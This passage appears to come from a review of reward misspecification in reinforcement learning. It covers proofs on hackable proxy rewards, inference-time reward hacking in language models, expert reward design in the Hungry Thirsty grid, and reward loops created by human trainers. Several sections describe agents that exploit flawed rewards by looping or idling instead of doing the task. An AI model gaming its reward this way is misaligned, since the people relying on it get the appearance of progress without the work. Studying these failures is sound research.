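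The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum. Each state-action pair contributes its reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. A policy is therefore a point in a space of discounted visit counts, and a reward function is a direction in which return increases. If two reward functions point in even slightly different directions, some small step from a typical policy raises return under one and lowers it under the other. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this, because those sets still leave room for small steps in every direction.

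A useful unhackable proxy does exist for a finite list of policies, because the list has gaps between its points. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The paper also extends the negative result to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. On large sets of policies, such a model will almost always reverse the ranking of some pair of policies, even if the reward function is perfect. For finite lists, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe model.

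Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as "arguably too strict". For example, a dishwashing robot might have a policy that solves climate change but leaves the plates dirty. Under this definition, that policy makes the proxy hackable, even though there is no need to worry that training for clean plates will find it. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the proxy's optimal policy does worse than the reference on the true reward.

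Hackability also doesn't measure the size of the loss. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two reference points for doing so. The first is the value people would get with no agent. The second, typically far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the first but stays far above the second.

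### Training hard on an imperfect proxy

If nearly every proxy is hackable, designers need to know how far they can optimise one before the true reward falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that use a proxy to improve a language model's answers after training. It proves that, for a broad class of these methods, the true reward either moves in only one direction as the proxy gets more influence or changes direction once. If the true reward rises and then falls, a designer who can measure it could increase the proxy's influence until the fall begins.

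Errors in a proxy also differ in how much they affect a learner. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient training, which makes outputs with above-average reward more likely. A wrong reward for an output has almost no effect if the untrained policy hardly ever produces that output. Some errors help. A mediocre output can become so likely that training stalls around it for an arbitrarily long time, so scoring it too low may speed up progress towards the best output. The proofs assume a simple kind of policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, but the experiments support the conclusion that partial credit can hold back a language model that starts out much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

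Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the opposite extreme, an agent capable enough to find the best policy for its proxy. The proxy scores outcomes, which may be whole trajectories, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment. They prove a minimum for the information about the true reward that the proxy has to contain if average performance is to stay above a safety threshold:

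bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and the value of optimising an arbitrary reward function. Dividing by p reflects the need for fallbacks. The agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes.

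Whether the minimum is practical to meet depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary-reward value of 0.01 (including the theorem's allowance for variation) and a p of one in a million, D is about 2.3 and the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, the information in 2.3 million yes-or-no answers. Collecting that much would be difficult but feasible. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger quantities for an agent that maintains a company's software, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes.

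The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of any other, which is plainly false of two histories that differ in a single log entry. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping need not help, because if similar outcomes are all reachable or all unreachable together, a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. This is the weakest step in the argument, because if a designer could describe one broad group of safe outcomes that a capable agent can nearly always reach, p would be close to 1 and the minimum would shrink to D.

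Their remedy for a poor proxy is to limit how far the agent optimises it. They prove that, however few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof assumes that the candidates for that policy are not all equally good, and it gives no method for finding the right amount of optimisation. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping the trained policy close to an earlier one or by stopping training early.

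The negative results also apply only to a reward function that stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can usually fix a particular failure after seeing it, and that feedback during training reduces how much the designer has to specify in advance. Much therefore depends on how designers write the first version and what they change after watching an agent learn.

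## Thirty experts observed while designing a reward

A finished reward function shows little about how its designer arrived at it, so Booth and colleagues observed thirty people trained in reinforcement learning for an hour each as they wrote a reward function for the same small task. Because the task is simple enough for a computer to work out the best policy under any reward function, the researchers could compare what people said while designing with what an ideal agent would do under their rewards.

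### The Hungry Thirsty grid

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced the task, called Hungry Thirsty, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each step it moves to a neighbouring square, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the last step. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. Drinking works only at the water and removes thirst, which then returns with 10 per cent probability at each step. An agent at the food can therefore eat for about ten steps before it has to go to the water and back.

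Every episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, or "fed steps" for short. A reward function for the task consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The task metric in this form is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues call it sparse because it rewards the agent only for being fed, not for drinking, even though the agent must drink to keep eating.

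In a version of the task that never ends, the best reward function Singh and colleagues found was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It encourages drinking by making a hungry agent's reward slightly less negative when it isn't thirsty (−0.01 instead of −0.05). It looks odd as a rating of the four conditions, because a fed agent gets twice as much reward when it is thirsty (1.0) as when it isn't (0.5).

There are twelve ways to place the food and water in the four corners. The walk between them takes 3 to 9 steps on a 4×4 grid and 5 to 16 on a 6×6 grid. The four numbers have to work for all twelve layouts, and a longer walk means more steps spent hungry for every meal.

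### An hour at the notebook

The participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. All had researched reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished among the ten best. The first twelve struggled with the 6×6 grid, so the researchers gave the other eighteen the 4×4 grid.

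Each participant chose the four rewards, a learning algorithm and its settings, including γ, and then trained at least three agents, thinking aloud throughout. The screen showed the number of fed steps in each episode, which gave participants a task score separate from the reward. It also showed the return under their own reward function and a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants could also watch a trained agent act and see whether it had settled in one place. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination of reward function, algorithm and settings.

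To avoid steering people towards trial and error, the researchers set up the notebook to start with the reward function in some sessions and the algorithm in others. Nearly everyone used trial and error anyway, as did 22 of the 24 practitioners in a separate survey by the same researchers. Twenty-eight of the thirty tried at least two reward functions, and the average was 4.1. Sixteen people pointed out a specific fault before making a change. Others were guessing, at least in part. Participant P28, for example, reasoned about three of the numbers and gave the fourth "some arbitrary small value".

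### How many reward functions were valid

The researchers tested each submission with *value iteration*, a method that computes the best policy from the rules of the environment, without trial-and-error learning. It gives every state a provisional value, then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest total that any action offers from that state, where the total is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. After enough repetitions the values settle, and the best action in each state is the one with the highest total. The calculation is quick because the 4×4 grid has only 64 states (sixteen squares times four combinations of hunger and thirst).

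For each layout, the researchers computed one policy from the task metric with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and another from the participant's reward function with the participant's own γ. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and compared the average numbers of fed steps. If the averages matched, the reward function was valid for that layout. This test removes the effect of luck in training, but the result depends on γ, so a sound reward function could fail because the participant chose an unsuitable γ.

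Of the 30 reward functions, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) fail to specify the task because the best policy under each does worse than it should in at least one layout. Eight of the twelve people on the larger grid submitted such a function, compared with eight of the eighteen on the smaller one. A longer walk between food and water would produce a difference in this direction, but the groups are small.

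Participants could easily have missed the fault, because the notebook drew a new layout each time they trained an agent, and a faulty reward function could look good on an easy layout. If all twelve layouts were equally likely, each training run had a one-in-three chance of placing food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

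### What the participants said

Booth and colleagues analysed the sessions using thematic analysis, a standard method for finding patterns in interviews and transcripts. They wrote a short summary of every statement, 990 in all, then condensed these into 212 narrow themes and those into ten broad ones. The broad themes include several ways of making decisions, from reasoning about the task to following folklore. P25, for example, had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important".

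Two of the narrow themes concern the return. In the first, 25 of the 30 participants (83%) weighed how good each state was and set the rewards accordingly. In the second, nine (30%) mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit a state. So at least four people did both.

P25 is the researchers' main example of grading. P25 ranked the agent's four possible states from best to worst and rewarded them accordingly: neither hungry nor thirsty (1.0), only hungry (0.3), only thirsty (−0.35), and both (−1.0). The ranking is defensible as a judgement of the agent's prospects, because an agent that is only hungry can go and eat, whereas one that is only thirsty first has to walk to the water. But the agent's return already includes what it later earns by eating, so P25's reward function rewards it for being ready to eat as well as for eating. Booth and colleagues report that the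 best policy under this reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever.

### Why P25's agent never eats

A rough estimate for the 4×4 layout with food and water nine steps apart shows how the rewards add up to this result. It assumes that each reward depends on the agent's condition after its action, that a drink always leaves the agent free of thirst for that step, and that the agent turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty. It ignores discounting and the first walk from the starting square.

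Staying at the water and drinking earns 0.3 per step. A successful trip to the food earns the following:

- one drink: 0.3
- nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- ten meals on average, the last of which leaves the agent thirsty: 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65
- nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty: 9 × −1.0 = −9

The total is 2.65 over 29 steps, or about 0.09 per step, less than a third of what the agent gets by staying put. Only 39% of trips go this well, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹ = 0.387. On the other trips the agent turns back without eating and gets −1 for every thirsty step. Over all trips, an agent that keeps trying to eat averages about −0.08 per step.

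The assumption about drinking does not affect the conclusion. If thirst could return in the same step as a drink, staying at the water would earn 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.17 per step, which is still much better than going to eat. Discounting at γ = 0.99 does not change which is better either.

Changing b from 0.3 to 0 would stop rewarding the agent for being hungry and not thirsty, but by the same estimate it would not make eating the better behaviour. Staying at the water would then earn 0 per step and trying to eat about −0.20, because the agent still loses so much reward on the walk back. With the other three numbers unchanged, b would have to fall below about −0.32. Participant P5 noticed this problem in their own design and said they were "penalizing the H ∧ T state too much", meaning hungry and thirsty, since the agent would receive the penalty on its way back to the water.

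The table gives the estimated reward per step for P25's function, for another participant's function and for the task metric.

| Reward function | Staying at the water | Going to eat, 3 steps apart | Going to eat, 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25: [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Task metric: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

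For P25 in the nearest layout, the two behaviours are too close for such a rough estimate to tell apart. For P23, the estimate matches the researchers' value iteration, in which the function was valid when food and water were in adjacent corners and invalid when they were farthest apart.

### A designer who saw the problem

P23 was one of the few experts who talked about accumulation. They warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry and not thirsty, and said that a negative reward for being hungry and thirsty made matters worse, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water" than look for food. P25's reward function fails in exactly this way. Yet P23 submitted a function that gives 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, the combination they had warned against.

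Booth and colleagues do not report when in the session P23 made the remark, so it may have come too late to affect the submission. Alternatively, P23 may have thought that a reward of 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty would outweigh the 0.5, as it does when the food is close. In either case, P23 understood the principle, but the submission needed a calculation for the longest walk.

### Does grading states cause the failures?

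Booth and colleagues conclude that participants wrote invalid reward functions mainly because they paid too little attention to accumulated reward. The examples support this, but the percentages alone do not establish it. The paper does not report validity separately for participants who graded states or mentioned accumulation. At least nine of the 25 participants who graded states submitted a valid function, since only 16 participants submitted invalid ones.

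Grading by itself is also harmless in this task if the designer grades the right thing. A designer who graded only hunger, giving 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 when it was, would have written the task metric. Problems arose when people also gave credit for not being thirsty, which is only a means to eating, because the agent could stay in that state for the whole episode.

The set-up may also have encouraged grading, because participants had to enter one number for each of four conditions, which made it natural to rank them. This format cannot express potential-based shaping, where the reward depends on the change from one state to the next, so participants who wanted to encourage drinking had no generally safe way to do it. Some participants might have thought more about sequences of behaviour if they had been free to choose the format.

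### Shaping without needing to

Any of the available algorithms could learn the task from [0, 0, 1, 1], so participants didn't need to add anything to the task metric. All but one (97%) still shaped their reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), ten of eleven participants also chose a dense reward over a sparse one for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. The Hungry Thirsty result is more telling because the sparse reward was known to work.

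The habit led to worse results even for participants whose function was valid on the easy layouts. Many of them kept editing and ended up with a function that worked less well with standard learners than one they had tried earlier. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but does badly on new data. A reward function is overfit if it does better than another function with one learning set-up but worse across a wider range of set-ups.

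To measure overfitting, the researchers trained three standard algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C), rather than the participants' own, on every reward function each person had tried. They counted a final choice as overfit if, with at least one of these algorithms, an earlier function beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four per episode. Of the 22 people who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid on the easy layouts, 15 had overfit by this measure.

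The difference could be large. P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which led to about 28 fed steps per episode with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which led to about 0.2.

The 68% figure probably overstates poor judgement. A participant who tried four functions gave the researchers nine chances to find a better one, because they tested each of the three earlier functions with three algorithms. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46%. The bonus also depended on how well an agent learned with the participant's own choice of algorithm and settings, so participants had good reason to fit the reward function to that algorithm, even if this made it worse with others.

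### The same rewards with different learners

In separate experiments without participants, Booth and colleagues tested how much the success of a reward function depends on the learner. They took 5,196 reward functions, drawing each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and leaving out functions that obviously favour staying at the water. They trained agents on each function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns, and repeated the training ten times for each setting. The score was the total number of fed steps over 2,000 training episodes, so fast learning counted as well as the final result.

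They then ranked the functions by score under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A second comparison used Q-learning, DDQN, PPO and A2C on the 6×6 grid. Because these algorithms take longer to train, it covered only 107 functions, all written by participants during their sessions and valid on the easy layouts.

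| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that a reward function that beats another at γ = 0.99 beats it at γ = 0.8 only about 54% of the time, barely above chance.

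Some reward functions performed very differently when the discount factor or learning algorithm changed. The researchers picked [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] as an extreme case and trained 1,000 more agents on it at each of two discount factors. Those agents averaged about 6 fed steps per episode at γ = 0.99 and about 47 at γ = 0.8. Agents trained on [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] averaged about 28 fed steps per episode with DDQN and 3 with A2C over 30 runs.

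The first of these functions is not obviously invalid. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so adding 1 to all four numbers leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives [0, 0, 0, 1.1], a reward for being fed and not thirsty. The poor result at γ = 0.99 is therefore more likely due to a failure of learning than to a bad optimal policy. One plausible reason is that a steady −1 adds up to −100 at γ = 0.99 but only to −5 at γ = 0.8, so a learner whose estimates start near zero would have to change them much more at γ = 0.99 to make them accurate.

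The near-zero correlations probably overstate how much the true rankings differ, because ten runs per function leave a lot of room for chance. For example, at γ = 0.8, [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] ranked first over ten runs. In the researchers' follow-up tests over 1,000 runs, it averaged about 44 fed steps per episode, while [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at γ = 0.99, averaged about 54. Booth and colleagues do not report how well two rankings from the same setting agree, which would have shown how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

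That second function came first at γ = 0.99 and, over 1,000 runs, did at least as well as the original winners at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. It is also a rescaled and shifted version of the task metric, since multiplying [0, 0, 1, 1] by 0.55 and subtracting 0.05 gives the same four numbers. With PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was [0, 0, 1, 1] itself. Shaping helped in some settings. At a learning rate of 0.25, [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05] averaged about 38 fed steps per episode, compared with 27 for the rescaled task metric. Still, several of the best results came from functions that added no real shaping to the task metric, and almost no participant used the metric unchanged.

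Overfitting also makes it harder to compare algorithms. If researchers tune a reward function with one algorithm and then test a second algorithm on it, the second may do worse only because the function suits the first. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend writing two reward functions. One defines the problem and stays fixed for evaluation, while the other helps the agent learn and counts as a setting of the algorithm. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), people repeatedly revised reward functions for a simulated robot arm, in an exercise designed to avoid functions that would work with one algorithm but fail with another.

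### How far the findings reach

The study covers one small grid world with an agreed task metric. In many real projects, the designer also has to decide what to measure, and nobody can compute the optimal policy to check the answer. Those conditions could raise the rate of mistakes above 53%. But professionals usually have more than an hour, can test more layouts and can ask colleagues. Most participants were students, including seven undergraduates, so "expert" here means someone with serious training rather than someone who designs reward functions for a living.

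The 30% figure is also an imperfect measure of how many people considered the return. Some may have thought about accumulation without saying so, particularly while operating a notebook and watching graphs. P23 described the problem correctly but still submitted a function that had it. Booth and colleagues don't report how closely independent coders agreed on the themes, so it is hard to tell how much the percentages depend on the coders' judgement. The validity results don't depend on that judgement, because they come from the submitted numbers.

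Later researchers have mostly reused the task and the published reward functions rather than observing experts again. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on a selection of these functions and variants of them. Agents trained on the five functions that gave a positive reward for being hungry and not thirsty averaged fewer than two fed steps in 200, compared with 30 to 52 for agents trained on the others.

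*Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, a student poster by Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor, suggests that human-written reward functions for the 4×4 grid are least reliable when behaviour is poor. The poster compares each function's ranking of trajectories with the task metric's ranking. Among the worst trajectories, 78% of the functions were misaligned with the metric, compared with 5% among the best. These percentages are only a rough guide because the poster does not give the cut-off for "misaligned". If the pattern holds, a reward function could correctly rank the good runs a designer has in mind and still mislead an untrained agent, which has only bad runs to compare.

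## Experiments with people who reward, specify or compare behaviour

The experts in the Hungry Thirsty study had all learned that an agent maximises a sum of rewards. Most people have never heard this, but researchers also train agents on their feedback. Experimenters have asked lay people to reward an agent while it learns, to write a reward function, and to pick the better of two short pieces of behaviour. The results differ between these activities, partly because experimenters told people that rewards add up in only some of the studies.

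### Rewarding an agent while it learns

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports six experiments on agents that got all their reward from a person watching them. The person pressed one key to reward the agent (+1) and another to punish it (−1), and could press several times for emphasis. A program learned from these key presses to predict how much reward the person would give for each action in each state, and the agent used the predictions as its reward function. In most of the experiments, the agent ran about forty rounds of value iteration between steps. It therefore nearly always followed the best policy for the rewards it had learned so far, and slow learning could not explain its failures.

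People who train agents with rewards and punishments tend to give more rewards. In a study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers did so during the first quarter of training, when agents usually behave worst. Knox and Stone later checked the records of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other person gave equal amounts. The eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game also gave more reward than punishment.

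So much praise is likely to create positive reward cycles, which Knox and Stone call positive circuits. Their first experiment was the mountain-car test described earlier, which used feedback that people had given to an agent with γ = 0. In the second, people trained agents live, and each agent's γ stayed fixed.

Knox and Stone recruited trainers online and asked them to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 squares. The robot started 19 moves from the water. Reaching the water ended an episode, and training stopped after five successes or 300 steps. The researchers randomly assigned each trainer a discount factor γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and kept data from 42 people.

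Agents succeeded less often as γ rose. Those with γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. At each value of γ, the agents that never reached the water were those whose trainers had given the most reward relative to punishment. Knox and Stone then searched the 42 learned reward functions for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them (83%). Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded had still created one.

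Everyone who trained an agent with γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most people who trained one with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Because Knox and Stone assigned γ at random, trainers were probably responding to how their agents behaved. They could have done so without working out how rewards add up, since an agent that walks in circles does more that deserves punishment.

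### Short-sighted agents and tasks that continue

An agent with γ = 0 avoids positive circuits because it doesn't add up rewards over time, so the trainer only has to praise the right action more than the wrong ones. Most earlier projects on learning from people used low discount factors, typically between 0 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone seem to have been the first to point out the pattern. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its weight.

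The third experiment tried a different remedy in the same maze. Reaching the water now sent the robot back to the start without ending the task, and later rewards still counted towards its return. With 107 trainers, agents did about equally well at every γ from 0 to 0.99. Agents with γ = 1 did somewhat worse, as expected in an endless task, where undiscounted totals can grow for ever.

The change works because reaching the water no longer ends the praise. A steady surplus of praise acts like a constant added to every reward, which does not change how policies rank in a task that never ends.

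A far-sighted agent also learned more from its trainer. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned the route and started them from each of ten squares that were not on it. Of the 19 such agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. When they blocked the usual route near the water, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 agents did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at γ = 0 or 0.7. A short-sighted agent learns which steps its trainer likes, so the trainer has to teach it again when the steps change. However, the agents may have visited different squares during training, which could account for part of the difference.

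The other three experiments tested whether the remedy still works in harder conditions. Value iteration over every state is impractical in a large task, so in the fourth experiment some agents used a planner that mostly updates squares near the agent. All agents had γ = 0.99, and the researchers kept data from 59 trainers. In the continuing task, agents with the full planner took 93 steps on average to first reach the water, and agents with the local planner took 272. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again the cause. Squares the agent has visited acquire positive values while unvisited ones stay at zero, so the agent keeps returning to places where its trainer has praised it.

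In the fifth experiment, they reused the nineteen mountain-car reward functions but sent the car back to the start whenever it reached the top. At every γ from 0.3 upwards, the car did better than when the episode ended at the top. At γ = 0.99, it took about 153 fewer steps per episode. Performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7, so the change did not fully solve the problem for this learner, which also updates its estimates mainly for states it has visited.

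The sixth experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. Without the pit, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because the agent could only escape further punishment by reaching the water. With the pit, the agent could escape sooner by falling in. Among another 59 trainers, the full planner in a continuing task again gave the best results. But when episodes ended at the pit or the water, the local planner was significantly more likely than the full planner to reach the water ten times. Knox and Stone think this was only because the local planner was worse at finding the positive circuits. They recommend short-sighted agents for current applications and far-sighted agents in continuing tasks for research.

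### Reward as a message

People may create positive circuits because they use rewards to communicate and don't expect the learner to try to collect them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared two accounts of how people teach. On the reinforcement account, the teacher offers rewards that the learner wants and will try to collect. On the communication account, the teacher uses rewards and punishments to signal that an action was right or wrong, and expects the learner to work out what the teacher has in mind.

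The researchers built a learner to match each account. The reward-maximising learner adds up feedback like any ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. The *action-signalling* learner considers many policies that the teacher might want and updates the probability of each one:

P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

Here π is a candidate policy, P(π) is its probability before any feedback, and fᵢ is the teacher's response to action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Each later factor is large if a teacher who wanted π would probably have responded with fᵢ. Rewarding the same correct step a hundred times makes this learner more confident that the step is right, but gives it no reason to go back and repeat it.

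The task was to teach a virtual dog to walk home on a grid of nine tiles. The correct route follows a path up two tiles and right two tiles, and the other four tiles are a garden that the dog must avoid. A teacher who rewards each correct step tells an action-signalling dog exactly what to do. A reward-maximising dog can walk back and forth along the path, collecting a reward on each forward step, and never reach home.

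In the first experiment, 39 people each responded to 24 single steps, each by a different dog. The scale ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). To judge loops through the garden, Ho and colleagues also asked people whether a dog would accept certain punishments in exchange for certain rewards, and used those answers instead of assuming that, say, one biscuit makes up for one shock. By this test, 36 of the 39 people (92%) produced at least one positive cycle. When the researchers treated the responses as numbers and computed the best policy at γ = 0.99, 38 of the 39 did.

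A follow-up with 80 people tested whether the mixture of treats and words had confused the earlier participants. One group could give only physical feedback, ranging from a shock to a biscuit, and the other could give only scolding and praise. 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group produced a positive cycle.

The numbers people gave fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts. Sixteen rewarded any step onto a path tile, even a step backwards, and punished steps into the garden. Neither account predicted the second pattern, which closely resembles the way most experts graded states in the Hungry Thirsty task. It is even easier to exploit, because the dog gets praise for steps in both directions along the path.

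A reasonable defence of these teachers is that praise fades once a pupil has mastered a task. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it received. After two days of perfect behaviour, the dog walked a six-step loop along the path, through the garden and back to the start. The 37 teachers gave it an average net reward of 0.67 for the loop. In a longer version with 41 teachers and seven perfect days, the average was 0.19, not distinguishable from zero, so praise had faded enough for the loop to roughly break even. But people still gave about 0.4 for each correct step, and Ho and colleagues did not test shorter loops that stayed on the path and out of the garden.

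### Teachers who watched the loop happen

In the final set of experiments, the learner responded to what people did. Three studies with 180 people each used four kinds of reward-maximising learner and two kinds of action-signalling learner. Each person taught one learner for ten "days" of at most ten steps each. Two studies presented the learner as a dog. The third presented it as a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. The researchers told people that their bonus depended on how the learner performed alone afterwards, so they had a reason to change a method that was failing.

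People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. The action-signalling learners usually finished the task as well, but the reward-maximising ones often kept walking around outside the house to collect more praise. Their teachers did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps in response. In the first study, people gave slightly larger rewards for those steps to the learners that could plan ahead, which were best able to exploit them. As in Knox and Stone's maze with the pit, better reward maximisers tended to do worse at the task.

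In simulations, a teacher taught the task to all six kinds of learner within the ten days, using a fixed rule that gave a large reward for entering the house and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. But the simulated teacher used this rule from the start, whereas a person had at most a hundred steps to notice the looping, find the cause and change the feedback. Nobody had told the participants that the learner was adding up their feedback. The experiments give strong evidence about how people reward by default, but they do not show how quickly people would adapt if this were explained to them.

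### Writing a reward function after seeing a total

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) gave people that explanation and got better results. The study compared reward functions with *goals*, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end of a task. Most participants had never taken a course in artificial intelligence. An introductory video showed them a robot gaining points for each action according to a table of scores, with the points added to a running total.

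Participants then watched a new video and had to write a goal and a reward function that would produce the same behaviour. The tasks were moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that needed charging. For the reward function, participants filled in a table with one row for each fact and one column for each action. A cell might give 50 points for ending the task while the robot was holding the suitcase. The researchers used value iteration to check whether the best policy under the table matched the video.

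| Version of the experiment | People | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, three tasks each | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed which facts became false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| One task, with scores for facts instead of fact–action pairs | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The large advantage for rewards in the main study came mostly from a misunderstanding about goals. People listed facts that had been true only halfway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. This made the goal impossible to achieve. A reward function can include points for an intermediate step without becoming impossible, so including these facts did less harm there. Once the videos made it clear when facts stopped being true, the two methods performed about equally, but that version of the study had only five participants.

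Another fifteen people read a finished specification and predicted which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They chose correctly 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions, compared with 33% for guessing. People still strongly preferred goals. Writing a reward function took them 149 seconds on average in the main study, compared with 82 seconds for a goal, and they rated it as more demanding.

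These results suggest that lay people can work with rewards to some extent, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people notice when a sum favours the wrong behaviour. Rani and colleagues point out that their tasks were deterministic and that agents could not get stuck in loops. Of the 21 correct reward functions in the main study, 16 gave points in more places than necessary. Experts also shaped rewards unnecessarily, but here the agent could not exploit the extra points by going round in circles. Even without that danger, 53% of the study's reward functions were wrong. The prediction test was also easier than a designer's job, because a designer has to think of the unwanted behaviour without first seeing it on video.

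### Comparing two pieces of behaviour

Many developers avoid asking people for numbers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a person typically sees two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. In a task with many steps, each piece is a *segment*, a short stretch of a trajectory. A program then looks for the reward function that makes the person's choices most probable. To do this, it needs a *preference model*, an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual form is

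P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B)),

where S_A and S_B are scores for the two segments. If the scores are equal, each segment has a 50% chance, and the chance of choosing A rises towards 100% as its lead grows.

The standard assumption is that the score is the segment's *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using *regret* instead, which measures how much the agent lost by not acting optimally. In a deterministic task without discounting,

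regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)],

where V is the highest return the agent can still get from a state. The score is then minus the regret, so less regret is better.

Suppose a robot five steps from its dock gets −1 for every step, so V(start) = −5. In segment A it takes two steps towards the dock and ends three steps away. In segment B it takes two steps in the opposite direction and ends seven steps away.

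| | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the dock | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| B: away from the dock | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the standard model predicts that people will choose A half the time. The regret model predicts 98%, since 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982. Almost anyone would choose A. The two models can also predict opposite choices. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a wall and another that scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The car that is about to crash has the higher partial return, because the segment stops before the collision.

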